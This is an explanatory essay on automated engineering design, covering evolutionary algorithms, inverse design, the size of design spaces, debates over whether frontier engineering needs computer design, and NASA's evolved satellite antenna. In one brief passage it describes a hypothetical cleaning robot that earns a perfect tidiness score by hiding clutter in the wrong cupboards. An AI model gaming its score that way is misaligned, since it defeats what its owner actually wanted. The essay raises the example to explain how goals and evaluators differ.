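# Evolutionary algorithms and machine learning for engineering design beyond human capacity

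## What is automated design, and what would lie beyond human capacity?

Automated design is the use of a computer to work out the form of a device from a statement of what it should do. In ordinary computer-aided design, a person draws the part and the computer calculates how it will behave. In automated design, the computer also produces the drawing, often after trying thousands of candidates. Engineers have applied it to antennas, optical chips, radio circuits and the foundations of floating wind turbines, and some of the results look unlike anything an engineer would draw. Such results have led to the claim that nanotechnology, quantum devices and other complex engineering will need designs beyond human capacity. Whether that is true depends on what "beyond human capacity" means, and the phrase has at least four possible meanings.

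### The three parts of automated design

One of the simplest examples of automated design is a program that Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, uses to design chips that send and receive radio signals. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), an article on the university's website, describes the procedure. The program divides the chip's layout into a three-dimensional grid of tiny cells, each either metal or empty, on as many as seven stacked layers. It starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal in cells chosen at random. After each change, it runs a full simulation of the circuit and keeps the change only if the circuit performs better.

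Nearly all automated design has the same three parts. The representation is the way of writing a design down so that a computer can change it. In the chip example it is the grid, but it can also be a graph or a program. The search is the rule for flipping cells and keeping improvements. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, which here is the simulation but could be a formula, a trained model or a physical test. Depending on the field, people also call the evaluator a fitness function, an objective or a reward. *Augmented Computational Design* (2023), which deals with architecture and construction, also separates describing designs from evaluating alternatives and deriving new ones.

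The design space is the set of all designs that a representation can express. *CODS* (2025), a theoretical model of computational design, describes it more broadly as "all possible design alternatives", but a search can find only those that the representation allows. A single-layer grid, for example, cannot express a wire that crosses over another without touching it. According to Gruet, earlier algorithmic work on radio chips used a single layer of metal, and Chenna's chips are smaller and perform better largely because he uses several.

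His method is an example of inverse design, which starts from the wanted performance and computes a structure that delivers it. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) gives the usual mathematical form: find the design $x$ in the design space $X$ that minimises

$$L(f(x), y^*) + R(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the performance the simulator predicts for $x$, $y^*$ is the performance the engineer wants, $L$ measures the mismatch between them, and $R$ penalises designs that break other engineering requirements, such as a minimum wire width. Engineers call the task topology optimisation when it involves deciding, point by point, where material should be. The problem seldom has just one answer, because quite different structures can have nearly the same performance.

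The formula uses a simulator in place of the real world, so engineers have to account for a simulation gap, the difference between how a design performs in the simulator and how it performs once built. The gap can be wide in optics. Schul, Mason and colleagues (2026) report in *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* that inverse-designed devices often contain features too small for a commercial factory to make, and that slight manufacturing variations can degrade their performance.

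### What the main methods do

An evolutionary algorithm scores a set of candidate designs, keeps the better ones, and alters and combines them to make new candidates. The evaluator only has to return a score, so the method works with almost any representation of a design, including the one a NASA team used to evolve a bent-wire antenna for a small satellite.

Gradient methods also need the evaluator to calculate how much a small change in each design variable would raise or lower the score. They then adjust all the variables at once in the direction that improves the score. The adjoint method makes this practical by calculating all these effects with the computation of about two simulations.

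A surrogate model is a fast trained model that scores designs in place of a slow simulator, without changing the search itself. Training it requires running many simulations beforehand, and its scores are least reliable for designs unlike the ones it trained on.

A generative model trained on example designs can take over proposing candidates. It produces new designs that resemble the examples, often to meet a stated requirement. The evaluator still has to check them, because a design can resemble good ones and perform badly.

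Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to raise a score. In design, the program usually learns to make a series of changes to a candidate. *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned this way, without example designs, which cells of a light-bending surface to switch between silicon and air.

Engineers combine these methods freely. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), part of a radio amplifier is a 15 by 15 grid of metal and non-metal squares. A genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, searches the possible arrangements of squares. A surrogate trained on about 75,000 circuits scores each candidate in under a millisecond. In *Generative Deep Learning Model for a Multi-level Nano-Optic Broadband Power Splitter* (2020), Tang, Kojima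 and colleagues trained a generative model on 15,000 patterns for a component that divides a beam of light. They then simulated 1,000 new patterns proposed by the model and added them to the training data. With this and one other change to the model, its designs for an even split passed about 90% of the light instead of 85%. These figures come from simulation; the researchers did not build the devices.

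### How large a design space is

A grid of 20 by 20 cells, each either metal or empty, has 2^400 possible designs, or about 2.6 × 10^120, because each cell doubles the number. Tahersima, Kojima and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Inverse Design of Integrated Nanophotonic Devices*, used a grid of this size to design a light splitter 2.6 micrometres across, with etched holes in place of metal. They reported that simulating such a device takes minutes to hours. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed no more than 10^120 elementary operations since it began. If each of those operations had checked one design, they would have covered less than half of the possible designs.

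Other design spaces are far larger than this one. Gruet gives 10^324 possible layouts for a single component of one of Chenna's chips. A cube of material 2 micrometres on a side, divided into 20-nanometre cells, has a million cells. If each cell has two possible states, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Schul and colleagues use this figure to show why blind search is hopeless. Gradient methods can still find a design in such a space in several hundred steps, each requiring two simulations. That design is a local optimum, which means that no small change improves it, but a better one may exist elsewhere in the space.

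So neither computers nor people can try every design. But a search is out of human reach only when the design space is large and people don't know where in it to look. There are about 10^141 possible strings of a hundred letters, yet people routinely write sentences of that length, because they know the language and never consider the other strings. Similarly, an engineer with a good theory can fill in a grid by drawing one of the few patterns that the theory predicts will work.

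A model trained on a tiny fraction of a very large design space can still be a useful surrogate for the simulator. Tahersima and colleagues trained a model on nearly 20,000 simulated designs out of 10^120, and its predictions for designs it had not seen correlated with the simulator's results at above 0.99. The unseen designs came from the same optimisation runs as the training data, so nobody should expect that accuracy for an arbitrary pattern of holes. Chenna estimates that generating training data for his chips would take several decades, which may well be right because the simulations are so slow. Gruet goes further and writes that no dataset will ever be large enough, but a design space of 10^324 does not by itself imply that.

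### Four meanings of "beyond human capacity"

Calling a design beyond human capacity may mean that people could not have searched the design space in the time they had, would not have thought of the design, cannot explain why it works, or cannot confirm that it is safe. These meanings often apply to the same design, which makes them easy to confuse. A few invented cases show how they differ.

Suppose a footbridge has 60 steel members and the supplier stocks 40 sizes of beam, which allows about 10^96 combinations. A program finds a lighter combination than any engineer could reach by hand. Only the search is beyond human capacity. The bridge is an ordinary truss with thick members where the forces are large, and an engineer can check it against the building code in an afternoon.

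Suppose a factory treats a thick oil in six steps, always in the order that the trade has used for decades. Six steps have 720 possible orders. A program scores them all and finds that filtering should come before cooling. A patient trainee could have done the same on paper, but nobody had, because nobody doubted the usual order. The result is easy to understand afterwards, because hot oil is thinner and passes through the filter more easily. The filter's data sheet shows that it can withstand the heat.

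Sometimes people could find and test a design themselves but cannot explain why it works. Suppose a laboratory robot tries thirty common additives, in five doses each, to stop the glaze on wall tiles from cracking, and one recipe works. Potters would have thought of trying those additives and could have fired the 150 tiles themselves. Routine tests show that the glaze is harmless. But nobody can explain why this recipe works when similar ones fail.

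Engineers can also thoroughly understand a design without being able to verify that it is safe. For example, a program might choose among twenty wall thicknesses for a steel canister that must hold radioactive waste for 10,000 years. Any engineer would consider the same twenty and could explain why a thicker wall lasts longer. But no one can run a 10,000-year test, and shorter tests rely on guesses about groundwater in the distant future.

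Real designs also move between these categories as people learn. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results from machine learning. In one, from a 2016 match, the Go-playing program AlphaGo placed a stone so unconventionally that some players suspected its operator had made a mistake. The move is now part of what Go players know. Similarly, a program proposed quantum-optics experiments that at first looked impossible to physicists, including one for a ten-dimensional entangled state of light.

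Explanations can also come late, so a design that nobody can explain now may be understood later. Chenna says of his chips that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and his supervisor Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such circuits for nearly thirty years, says much the same. That may be changing for simpler chips of this kind, with one layer of metal. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave a language model text maps of 22 layouts and asked it to describe each as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of standard components that would behave in the same way. The model traced the connections correctly in all 22. The explanation is only partial, because the model was much worse at identifying what the layouts were for and misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz.

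Of the four meanings, search and ideas determine whether engineers need automated design, and confirmation determines whether they can rely on it. Explanation matters for reliance only to the extent that confirmation depends on it. A foundry has fabricated Chenna's chips, and anyone with the right instruments can measure whether one amplifies a signal, with or without a theory of how it works. Some designs can also be formally verified, which means that a machine-checked mathematical proof shows the design meets a written specification. Such a proof can hold for a design that nobody understands, but it covers only what the specification contains.

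### What people still supply

In automated design, people still state the goal, choose the components, provide the evaluator and decide whether to build. *Agentic Architect* (2026) is a system in which a language model evolves parts of a computer processor. Before the search begins, a human architect defines the objective, such as performance per watt. The framework also needs a simulator, limits on the hardware and a starting design, and the whole configuration stays fixed while the search runs. Chenna's program has a similar limit, since it may produce only layouts that existing factories can make.

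It is easy to confuse the goal with the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner wants a tidy house. If the score measures visible clutter, the robot can get a perfect score by hiding things in the wrong cupboards. The search responds only to the score, so anything the owner wanted but left out of the score has no effect on the result.

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes unusually far in automating the rest. It uses language models to run established engineering software, and it designed a foundation for a 20-megawatt floating wind turbine that needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a design from a team of more than 200 people. The requirements, physics solvers and safety standards still came from outside the system, as did the 11 real projects used to calibrate its internal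 score. The researchers set the pass mark for that score at 85 out of 100.

They then submitted the best candidate, which had scored 91, to the China Classification Society, a body that certifies ships and offshore structures. Its experts asked for clarification three times, and the design was refined before they approved it in principle. The researchers take this as proof that the internal score predicts professional judgement. One design that passed after changes is weak evidence for that, since nobody submitted a low-scoring design to see whether it would fail. The approval covers only the concept. The foundation still needs detailed design, fabrication inspection and final approval before it can be installed at sea.

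## Why might engineering at the frontier need automated design?

The turbine foundation needs less steel than a human team's design, but engineers built floating wind turbines long before a program designed a foundation for one. Automated design can do a task better than people without being necessary for it. The view that frontier engineering needs automated design includes three claims, each stronger than the last.

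The effort claim is that automated design saves work, because engineers could produce an equally good design but would need more time or more people. The performance claim is that people can design a working device but cannot match the best automated designs. The necessity claim is that some technologies will never work unless computers design them.

Anyone can test the effort claim by timing a team of engineers as they try to match an automated design. To test the performance claim, specialists should get the same simulator and manufacturing rules as the automated method, and plenty of time. The claim holds up if they still fall short. The necessity claim is nearly impossible to prove, because it implies that no person will ever find a working design, and one working device designed by hand would refute it for that technology. The best realistic evidence for it would be that capable people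 tried and failed for a long time before an automated method succeeded.

Impressive results from automated design often don't show that it was needed. The Foresight Institute's *Automated engineering with genetic algorithms* describes how researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison used computer models to sort through billions of combinations of factors in a diesel engine. The new designs used less fuel and polluted less, but people had already been building diesel engines for generations. The turbine foundation is only modest evidence even of better performance, because it was compared with one finished design, and nobody knows what the same team would have designed if asked to save more steel.

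### When parts interact

The simplest argument for automated design is that each added part multiplies the number of possible designs, so people soon cannot examine them all. That number matters little, though, if people know where in the design space to look. For the argument to hold, the parts must also interact, so that engineers cannot settle them one at a time, and computers must be able to search such a space better than people do.

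Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gives an example of how much interaction matters. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, or 10^20 combinations. A burglar trying them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, the burglar can set the dials one by one and needs about 500 attempts. The number of combinations is the same, but the clicks let the burglar solve each dial separately.

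Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that most complex systems resemble the faulty safe. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only a few parts. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which is little comfort to Tempus.)

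Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms contain thinly partitioned cubicles. Heat evens out within each room in hours but between rooms only over days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures throughout the building will change.

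Engineers create this property on purpose when they divide a product into modules. Someone who designs a laptop's power supply needs to know how much current the processor draws, but not where its transistors are. If 400 parts all affect one another, an engineer has 79,800 pairs to consider. Dividing the parts into 20 modules of 20 leaves 3,800 pairs inside the modules and 190 pairs of modules, or about 4,000 in all. People have built airliners and telephone networks this way, so a huge design space does not prove that they need automated design.

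However, modules only work where the interactions between them stay weak. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on Simon's work, identifies non-linearity as a problem for his view. In a non-linear system, a faint influence from one module can have a large effect on another. Simon conceded that complex systems without a modular structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

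Some small devices that work with waves seem to be systems of this kind. In the tiny light splitter designed by Tahersima and colleagues, light that scatters off one hole can reach all the others. Engineers usually prevent such interactions by keeping components apart, which takes up space. A program that can handle the interactions can pack the components together. This supports the performance claim wherever small size is valuable. Supporting the necessity claim would require a useful device that has no modular version, however bulky or wasteful. Light splitters don't meet that test, because people also make larger ones from conventional parts.

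Any search, human or automated, needs some sign that it is getting closer to a solution, so computers may also fail where people do. Simon named two sources of guidance: feedback during the search and experience with similar problems. People have less experience to draw on at the frontier, so they lose much of their usual advantage there. Meanwhile, the adjoint method gives a computer feedback on every design variable at once, by calculating how a small change in each would affect the design's score, even when the variables affect one another. Automated design should therefore have its greatest advantage on problems whose parts interact too much for people to work on separately, but where small changes still raise or lower the score.

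A good test would be for one factory to make the best modular device and the best unrestricted one, first at the same size and then with the modular device allowed to grow. If the larger modular device matches the unrestricted one, automated design has saved space. If the modular device can't match it however large it gets, the claim that automated design improves performance is much stronger.

### Where intuition fails

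Another argument is that people have no feel for how waves, quantum systems and molecules behave. Interference is a good example. Take two light waves that each produce a brightness of 1 when alone. Together they produce a brightness of

$$2 + 2\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ measures how far one wave lags behind the other. The result can be anything from 0 to 4, so adding light to light can produce darkness. Quantum experiments follow similar arithmetic, with the possible paths of a particle in place of the waves. Anyone can learn the rule for two waves. With 400 waves there is a cosine term for each of the 79,800 pairs, and nobody can picture the sum.

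The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggests that AI may be much better than people at thinking about molecular systems. People evolved to be good at recognising faces because faces mattered to their survival, he says, but they have no comparable talent for seeing how a protein will fold or where to put metal atoms inside a tube. His argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence for Nanoscale Design* (Duettmann and Lewis, 2018), a report on two workshops held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology.

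According to IEEE's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, designers of radio chips have traditionally chosen a standard template by intuition and then adjusted it, and there is no reason to think this gives the best possible design.

But mathematics, instruments and years of practice can give engineers an intuition for things they never see, and some optics researchers argue that designers should keep seeking physical understanding for this reason. Nobody evolved to picture radio waves, yet the same abstract calls these chips the bedrock of wireless networks. Computers didn't evolve to understand molecules either, so any advantage they have must come from their simulators and training data, which may be poor. Standard templates are probably not optimal, but the best design could be 1% better or twice as good.

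If the argument succeeds, it supports the performance claim, but it would support the necessity claim only for a device that theory, like intuition, could not help people design. To separate the effect of poor intuition from that of the number of options, a test could give experienced designers and a program two problems with equally large design spaces, such as a steel truss and a light splitter. Both would use the same simulators for the same number of hours. If people fell behind the program only on the splitter, poor intuition for waves would be a likely cause. If they fell equally far behind on both, the number of options would be enough to explain it.

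### The rising cost of new ideas

Some economists think that ideas in general are becoming more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by that number. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity has therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about once a decade. The paper found falling research productivity in every industry,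 product and group of firms it examined.

A possible reason is that newcomers have more to learn. Benjamin Jones (a different Jones from the one above) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that inventors are born knowing almost nothing and absorb knowledge at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study longer or specialise more narrowly and work in teams. He gives the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

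Jones looked for these effects in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical categories he examined. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. He also found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes with a public website of birthdays. Their age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade, although these inventors were not a random sample.

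Jones also found that fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists but, surprisingly, their inventors did not start any later. He explains that people choosing a career avoid fields that demand much more study than others for the same income, so inventors in demanding fields study for about as long as everyone else and learn a narrower part of the subject.

Automated design looks attractive because software doesn't have to start from scratch with each new generation of engineers. A simulator that combines optics, heat flow and manufacturing limits can be copied in seconds, while specialists in those three fields take decades to train and then have to understand one another.

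The economic trend is disputed, however. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had increased. Patents were also about as closely linked to productivity growth as before, but the growth that patents did not explain had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* offers other explanations, such as growing barriers between an idea and a finished product, or scientific institutions that waste money.

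These findings and the one about Moore's law can both be true. If firms now patent smaller steps, patents per researcher can rise even as each doubling takes more work. But the dispute matters for automated design. EIG argues in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* that adding many AI researchers is the right remedy only if low research productivity is holding growth back. If the problem is in building or selling things, more designs will not help much.

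Even if ideas are harder to find, machines may not be able to find them. The history of computer chips is a warning, because chip designers were among the earliest users of automated design. By the mid-1980s, software could turn a description of a chip's function into a detailed layout, but the number of researchers behind Moore's law still kept growing. It might have grown even faster without the software, but we can't tell from the figures.

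At most, this argument supports the effort claim. Automated design could still be necessary in practice if, without the effort it saves, a technology would cost more than anyone would ever pay. To test the argument, economists could compare similar fields that adopted automated design at different times, and see whether the research needed for a fixed improvement, such as a 10% lighter part, fell after adoption. Counting patents would be a poor substitute, since a program can produce many slightly different designs that may each qualify for a patent.

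### Designing molecular machines

The hope that automated design would help create molecular nanotechnology is forty years old. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) predicted assemblers, machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. He expected automated engineering to speed their arrival.

His main evidence was EURISKO, a program developed by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford University. It used rules of thumb to explore a subject, and it could invent new rules and judge which ones worked. Lenat gave it the 200 pages of rules for a naval war game and a program that simulated battles. EURISKO evolved fleets overnight, and Lenat culled them in the morning. Other players laughed at the strange fleet he took to the 1981 national tournament, but it beat them all. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit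 and EURISKO the rest. The program also proposed new electronic devices for three-dimensional chips.

Drexler reasoned that similar programs, equipped with software for simulating molecules, would invent molecular machines. The programs would also let engineers prepare designs before there were assemblers to build them, which would make progress especially fast once assemblers arrived. This is a claim about effort, since he did not think that assemblers were beyond human designers. He wrote that engineers could already be confident of building them through protein design.

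The argument is weak where it moves from war games to molecules. A program can simulate a game exactly because the game consists of its rules. Molecular simulators are only approximations, so the gap between simulation and reality could be wide.

The Foresight Institute's workshops produced a more concrete plan. In the system Duettmann and Lewis describe, a person would state what a molecular device should do and what it may contain. Genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, would then evolve small programs that each build a molecule. Simulators would score the molecules, with surrogate models to speed up the work. The plan was to add all this to CANDO, a software package for molecular design written by the chemist Christian Schafmeister.

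Schafmeister had also spent about 15 years developing building blocks that join through pairs of bonds to form stick-like molecules. Chemists can attach any of about 100 chemical groups at each position, so a molecule with ten positions has about 10^20 versions, as many as Simon's safe has settings. Schafmeister hoped to find versions that would stop HIV from entering cells or turn methane into methanol. The report suggests starting with an easier target, such as a filter that lets water through but holds back urea.

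This case supports both Simon and the advocates of automated design. Schafmeister said that his molecules were much easier to design with than most others, so a person had made the search manageable by inventing a good module. But he also said that these blocks could form trillions of different catalysts, far more than chemists could possibly make. When chemists can make almost any of the candidates, the bottleneck is choosing well among them.

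Elsewhere the bottleneck may be fabrication or measurement. The workshop participants' wish list included better molecular models, a reliable database of the structures of molecular machines, and ways to avoid slow and expensive experiments. They described software that could narrow two million candidate drug molecules down to a thousand. Perhaps ten or twenty of those would bind well to the target, but the software could not identify them. They also mentioned an organisation with 125 billion molecules that bind to a single protein, possibly at different places on it. The participants had plenty of candidates but lacked a reliable way to evaluate them, and a better search method can't make up for poor evaluation. That was in 2018, and researchers have since used trained models to design proteins that work in the laboratory.

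For assemblers, fabrication is the more obvious obstacle. A design may well be necessary, but it is of little use until someone has the tools to build it. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argued that nobody was likely to build an assembler without first having a design, and that publishing workable designs would shorten the wait considerably. They thought the whole job, including early prototypes, could plausibly take one to two decades. More than two decades have passed, and nobody has built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler described.

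Laboratories could find a particular field's bottleneck by trying to build a batch of designs that simulators rate highly. If they can't make most of them, the field needs better fabrication. If they can make them but most fail, it needs a better way to evaluate designs. If most of them work, automated design is useful there, and it is plausibly necessary where skilled people had tried for years to design something for the same purpose and failed.

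## How does evolutionary search arrive at a design?

Only the evaluator's scores guide an evolutionary algorithm, so its results can only be as good as those scores. Two older hardware examples are an antenna that NASA flew in 2006 and a circuit that relied partly on cells with no wires to the rest of it.

### The loop

The search starts from an initial population of candidate designs, usually generated at random by a program. Nearly all of them will be useless, but the search can proceed as long as some are slightly better than others. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved circuits on reconfigurable chips, where a random circuit usually scores zero because nothing reaches the output pin. They sampled random circuits, typically a few dozen, until one scored a little above zero, and then made the whole first population from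 it.

Once the evaluator has scored every candidate, the algorithm selects parents from among them. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a population of 50. His program copied the best candidate unchanged into the next generation and chose parents for the other 49 by rank, so the best candidate had about twice as many offspring as one ranked in the middle. Weaker candidates still had some offspring, which is useful because the best design so far may not lead to a better one.

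Mutation makes small random changes to each child. Thompson wrote each circuit as a string of 1,800 bits, and his program flipped an average of 2.7 bits per child. Recombination, or crossover, builds a child from two parents. The simplest version cuts both parents at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. If ones are good and zeros are bad, cutting 11110000 and 00001111 in the middle can produce 11111111. Crossover works best when the two halves function independently, like Simon's modules. If they depend on each other, the child is often worse than either parent.

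The new candidates replace the old ones, and the program scores them. It stops when a design meets the specification, when time runs out or when scores stop improving. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes a program that stopped after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10.

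The loop can be much smaller. Chenna's program for radio chips uses one parent and one child at a time, with no recombination.

### A worked example

A convenient test problem is a string of n bits in which each bit has one correct setting and the score is the number of correct bits. The program copies its current string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so one bit flips on average. The copy replaces the current string if it scores at least as high.

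With n = 10 and 3 bits wrong, the chance that a child repairs exactly one bit and disturbs nothing else is

$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.12.$$

Three of the ten bits need repair, and each bit flips with probability 0.1, so the chance of repairing exactly one and leaving the other nine unchanged is about 0.12. Rarer improvements, such as repairing two bits and spoiling one, bring the total chance of a better child to about 0.14, so the program needs about seven attempts on average. Raising the flip probability to 0.3 would slow the search, because the chance of a clean single repair would fall below 0.04.

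The same reasoning gives a running time for strings of any length. When k of the n bits are wrong, the chance of a clean repair is at least k/(en), where e is about 2.72. The program therefore waits en/k trials or fewer, on average, for the next improvement. Adding up the waits as the number of wrong bits falls from n to 1 gives

$$en\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right),$$

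which is roughly e·n·ln n. For n = 100 that is about 1,250 trials, although there are 2^100 possible strings, or about 10^30. Progress slows towards the end. With 50 bits wrong, the next improvement takes about five trials, while the last wrong bit takes about 270, because almost every flip now hits a bit that was already correct.

This is Simon's faulty safe with a quieter lock. The burglar learns how many dials are right after each attempt, but not which ones.

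### When partial progress earns nothing

Now suppose that the evaluator gives one point if all 100 bits are correct and nothing otherwise. A string with 99 correct bits scores no better than one with 50, so the program searches at random until it finds the answer. That takes on the order of 2^100 trials, or about 40 million billion years at a million trials per second. Password checks are designed this way because telling visitors how many characters they had right would make passwords much easier to guess.

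Smaller gaps in the score also slow the search a great deal. If the next improvement to a 100-bit string requires two particular bits to flip together, the program needs about 27,000 trials on average to make it, and about 2.7 million if it requires three.

Thompson ran into this problem when he tried to evolve a circuit that would produce one voltage for a low tone and another for a high tone. In his early attempts, the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital one from a zero, and the search failed. He then scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, so a circuit that responded even slightly differently to them scored slightly higher. But because of small quirks in the measurement, circuits that just passed the input straight to the output also got some credit, and the search got stuck on them. He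 had to recalibrate the score so that such circuits got no credit.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs, provided the methods never test the same design twice. Averaged this way, a program that always keeps its worst candidates does as well as one that keeps its best. To see why, suppose there are four designs, each scoring 0 or 1, which allows 16 possible sets of scores. After a program has tested three designs, two of those sets still fit the results, one giving the fourth design a 0 and the other a 1. The first three results therefore don't help predict the fourth, so no rule for choosing the next design has an advantage.

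The theorem doesn't imply that all methods are equally good at engineering. Almost all of the score assignments in the average have no pattern, so one design's score gives no clue about the scores of similar designs. In real devices, similar designs usually perform similarly. For example, bending an antenna wire by one more degree usually changes the antenna's performance only a little, and evolutionary search takes advantage of that regularity. The theorem also counts only the designs tested, not the time a method takes to choose them.

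It does imply that a method can do better than chance only if it suits the problem. On the bit-counting problem, a program that flipped the bits one at a time, keeping each flip that raised the score, would need at most 101 trials instead of 1,250. It is faster because it assumes the bits don't interact. Evolutionary search assumes only that designs similar to a good one are often good too. That assumption holds for many more problems, but the search takes more trials.

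### Evolving programs, and keeping variety

A fixed-length string of bits is awkward when nobody knows how many parts a design should have. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves small programs, usually structured as trees. Mutation replaces a branch of the tree with a new one, and recombination swaps branches between two parents. One of the two algorithms Lohn and colleagues used for their antenna evolved such programs. The commands resemble those for steering the turtle in Logo, a programming language for children. A program that turns by 30 degrees and then goes forward by one centimetre adds one straight piece of wire, and a fork in the program makes a fork in the antenna. Evolved programs usually contain unnecessary steps, and the one for the best antenna had up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough.

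Quality-diversity search looks for many good designs that differ from one another. Its best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The engineer picks a few features, such as an antenna's height and weight, and divides the possible values into a grid. Each square of the grid holds the best design found so far in its range of heights and weights. The program takes a stored design at random, mutates a copy, then scores the copy and measures its features. If the matching square is empty or holds a worse design, the program stores the copy there.

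A tall antenna therefore competes only with other tall antennas. At the end, the engineer can see how much performance each extra centimetre or gram adds. The method can also help a search for a single best design, because it keeps unusual candidates that an ordinary algorithm would discard, and one of them may be the ancestor of a very good design.

### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission was meant to test new technology on three satellites, each about half a metre across, and to measure how the Sun affects Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. Each antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, weigh less than 165 grams, work at frequencies near 7.2 and 8.5 gigahertz, and cover a wide range of directions. A contractor at New Mexico State University designed one by conventional methods,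 with four wires wound into a helix, while a NASA team worked separately on an evolved design.

Lohn and colleagues chose the general form themselves, based on their experience with wire antennas. It had four identical arms, each turned 90 degrees from the next, so the algorithms had to evolve only one arm. The first algorithm used the turtle-like programs, and the second used the coordinates of each bend, which came to 12 numbers for an arm with four straight segments.

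The evaluator was a standard electromagnetic simulator. To save time, it treated the top of the satellite as an infinite metal sheet, and the team later rechecked the best designs on a sheet of the right size and shape. The first algorithm tried to minimise a score made of three terms:

F = reflection × gain × outliers.

The reflection term measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna joins its cable. A perfect joint has a value of 1, and the mission required less than 1.2 for transmission. The score added a penalty above 1.15 and gave no reward for going below 1.1, which was already good enough. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction. The evaluator sampled it in about 800 directions and penalised any value below 0.5 decibels. The requirement was 0 decibels, so the higher threshold left a margin for simulator errors. The last term added a further penalty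 for each direction that fell below 0 decibels.

The team also allowed for differences between the simulated antennas and the ones that would be built. The program scored each antenna several times, each time with small random errors in the angles of the bends and the thickness of the wire, and kept only the worst score. An antenna that worked only when built perfectly would therefore score poorly. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies.

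The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. Lohn and colleagues report that the antenna with forked arms met all the performance requirements in a test chamber, although the measured reflection was slightly too high. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they corrected the mismatch. Designing and building the antenna took about three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

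Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's, but the contractor was designing for a different goal. The mission's managers wanted extra gain at low angles and would accept a helix that did not strictly meet the formal requirements.

The forked antenna was already going through flight qualification when NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the antenna also had to send at least a weak signal straight up. A symmetrical four-armed antenna can't do this, because the signals from its arms cancel out in that direction. Every candidate in the design space had this flaw, so further evolution would not have helped.

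Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain that the team changed the representation to a single arm and ruled out forks, which had been hard to build precisely. The satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, so the new score penalised antennas whose gain was uneven around the axis. Within a month of the change, the team had evolved a new antenna and built a prototype.

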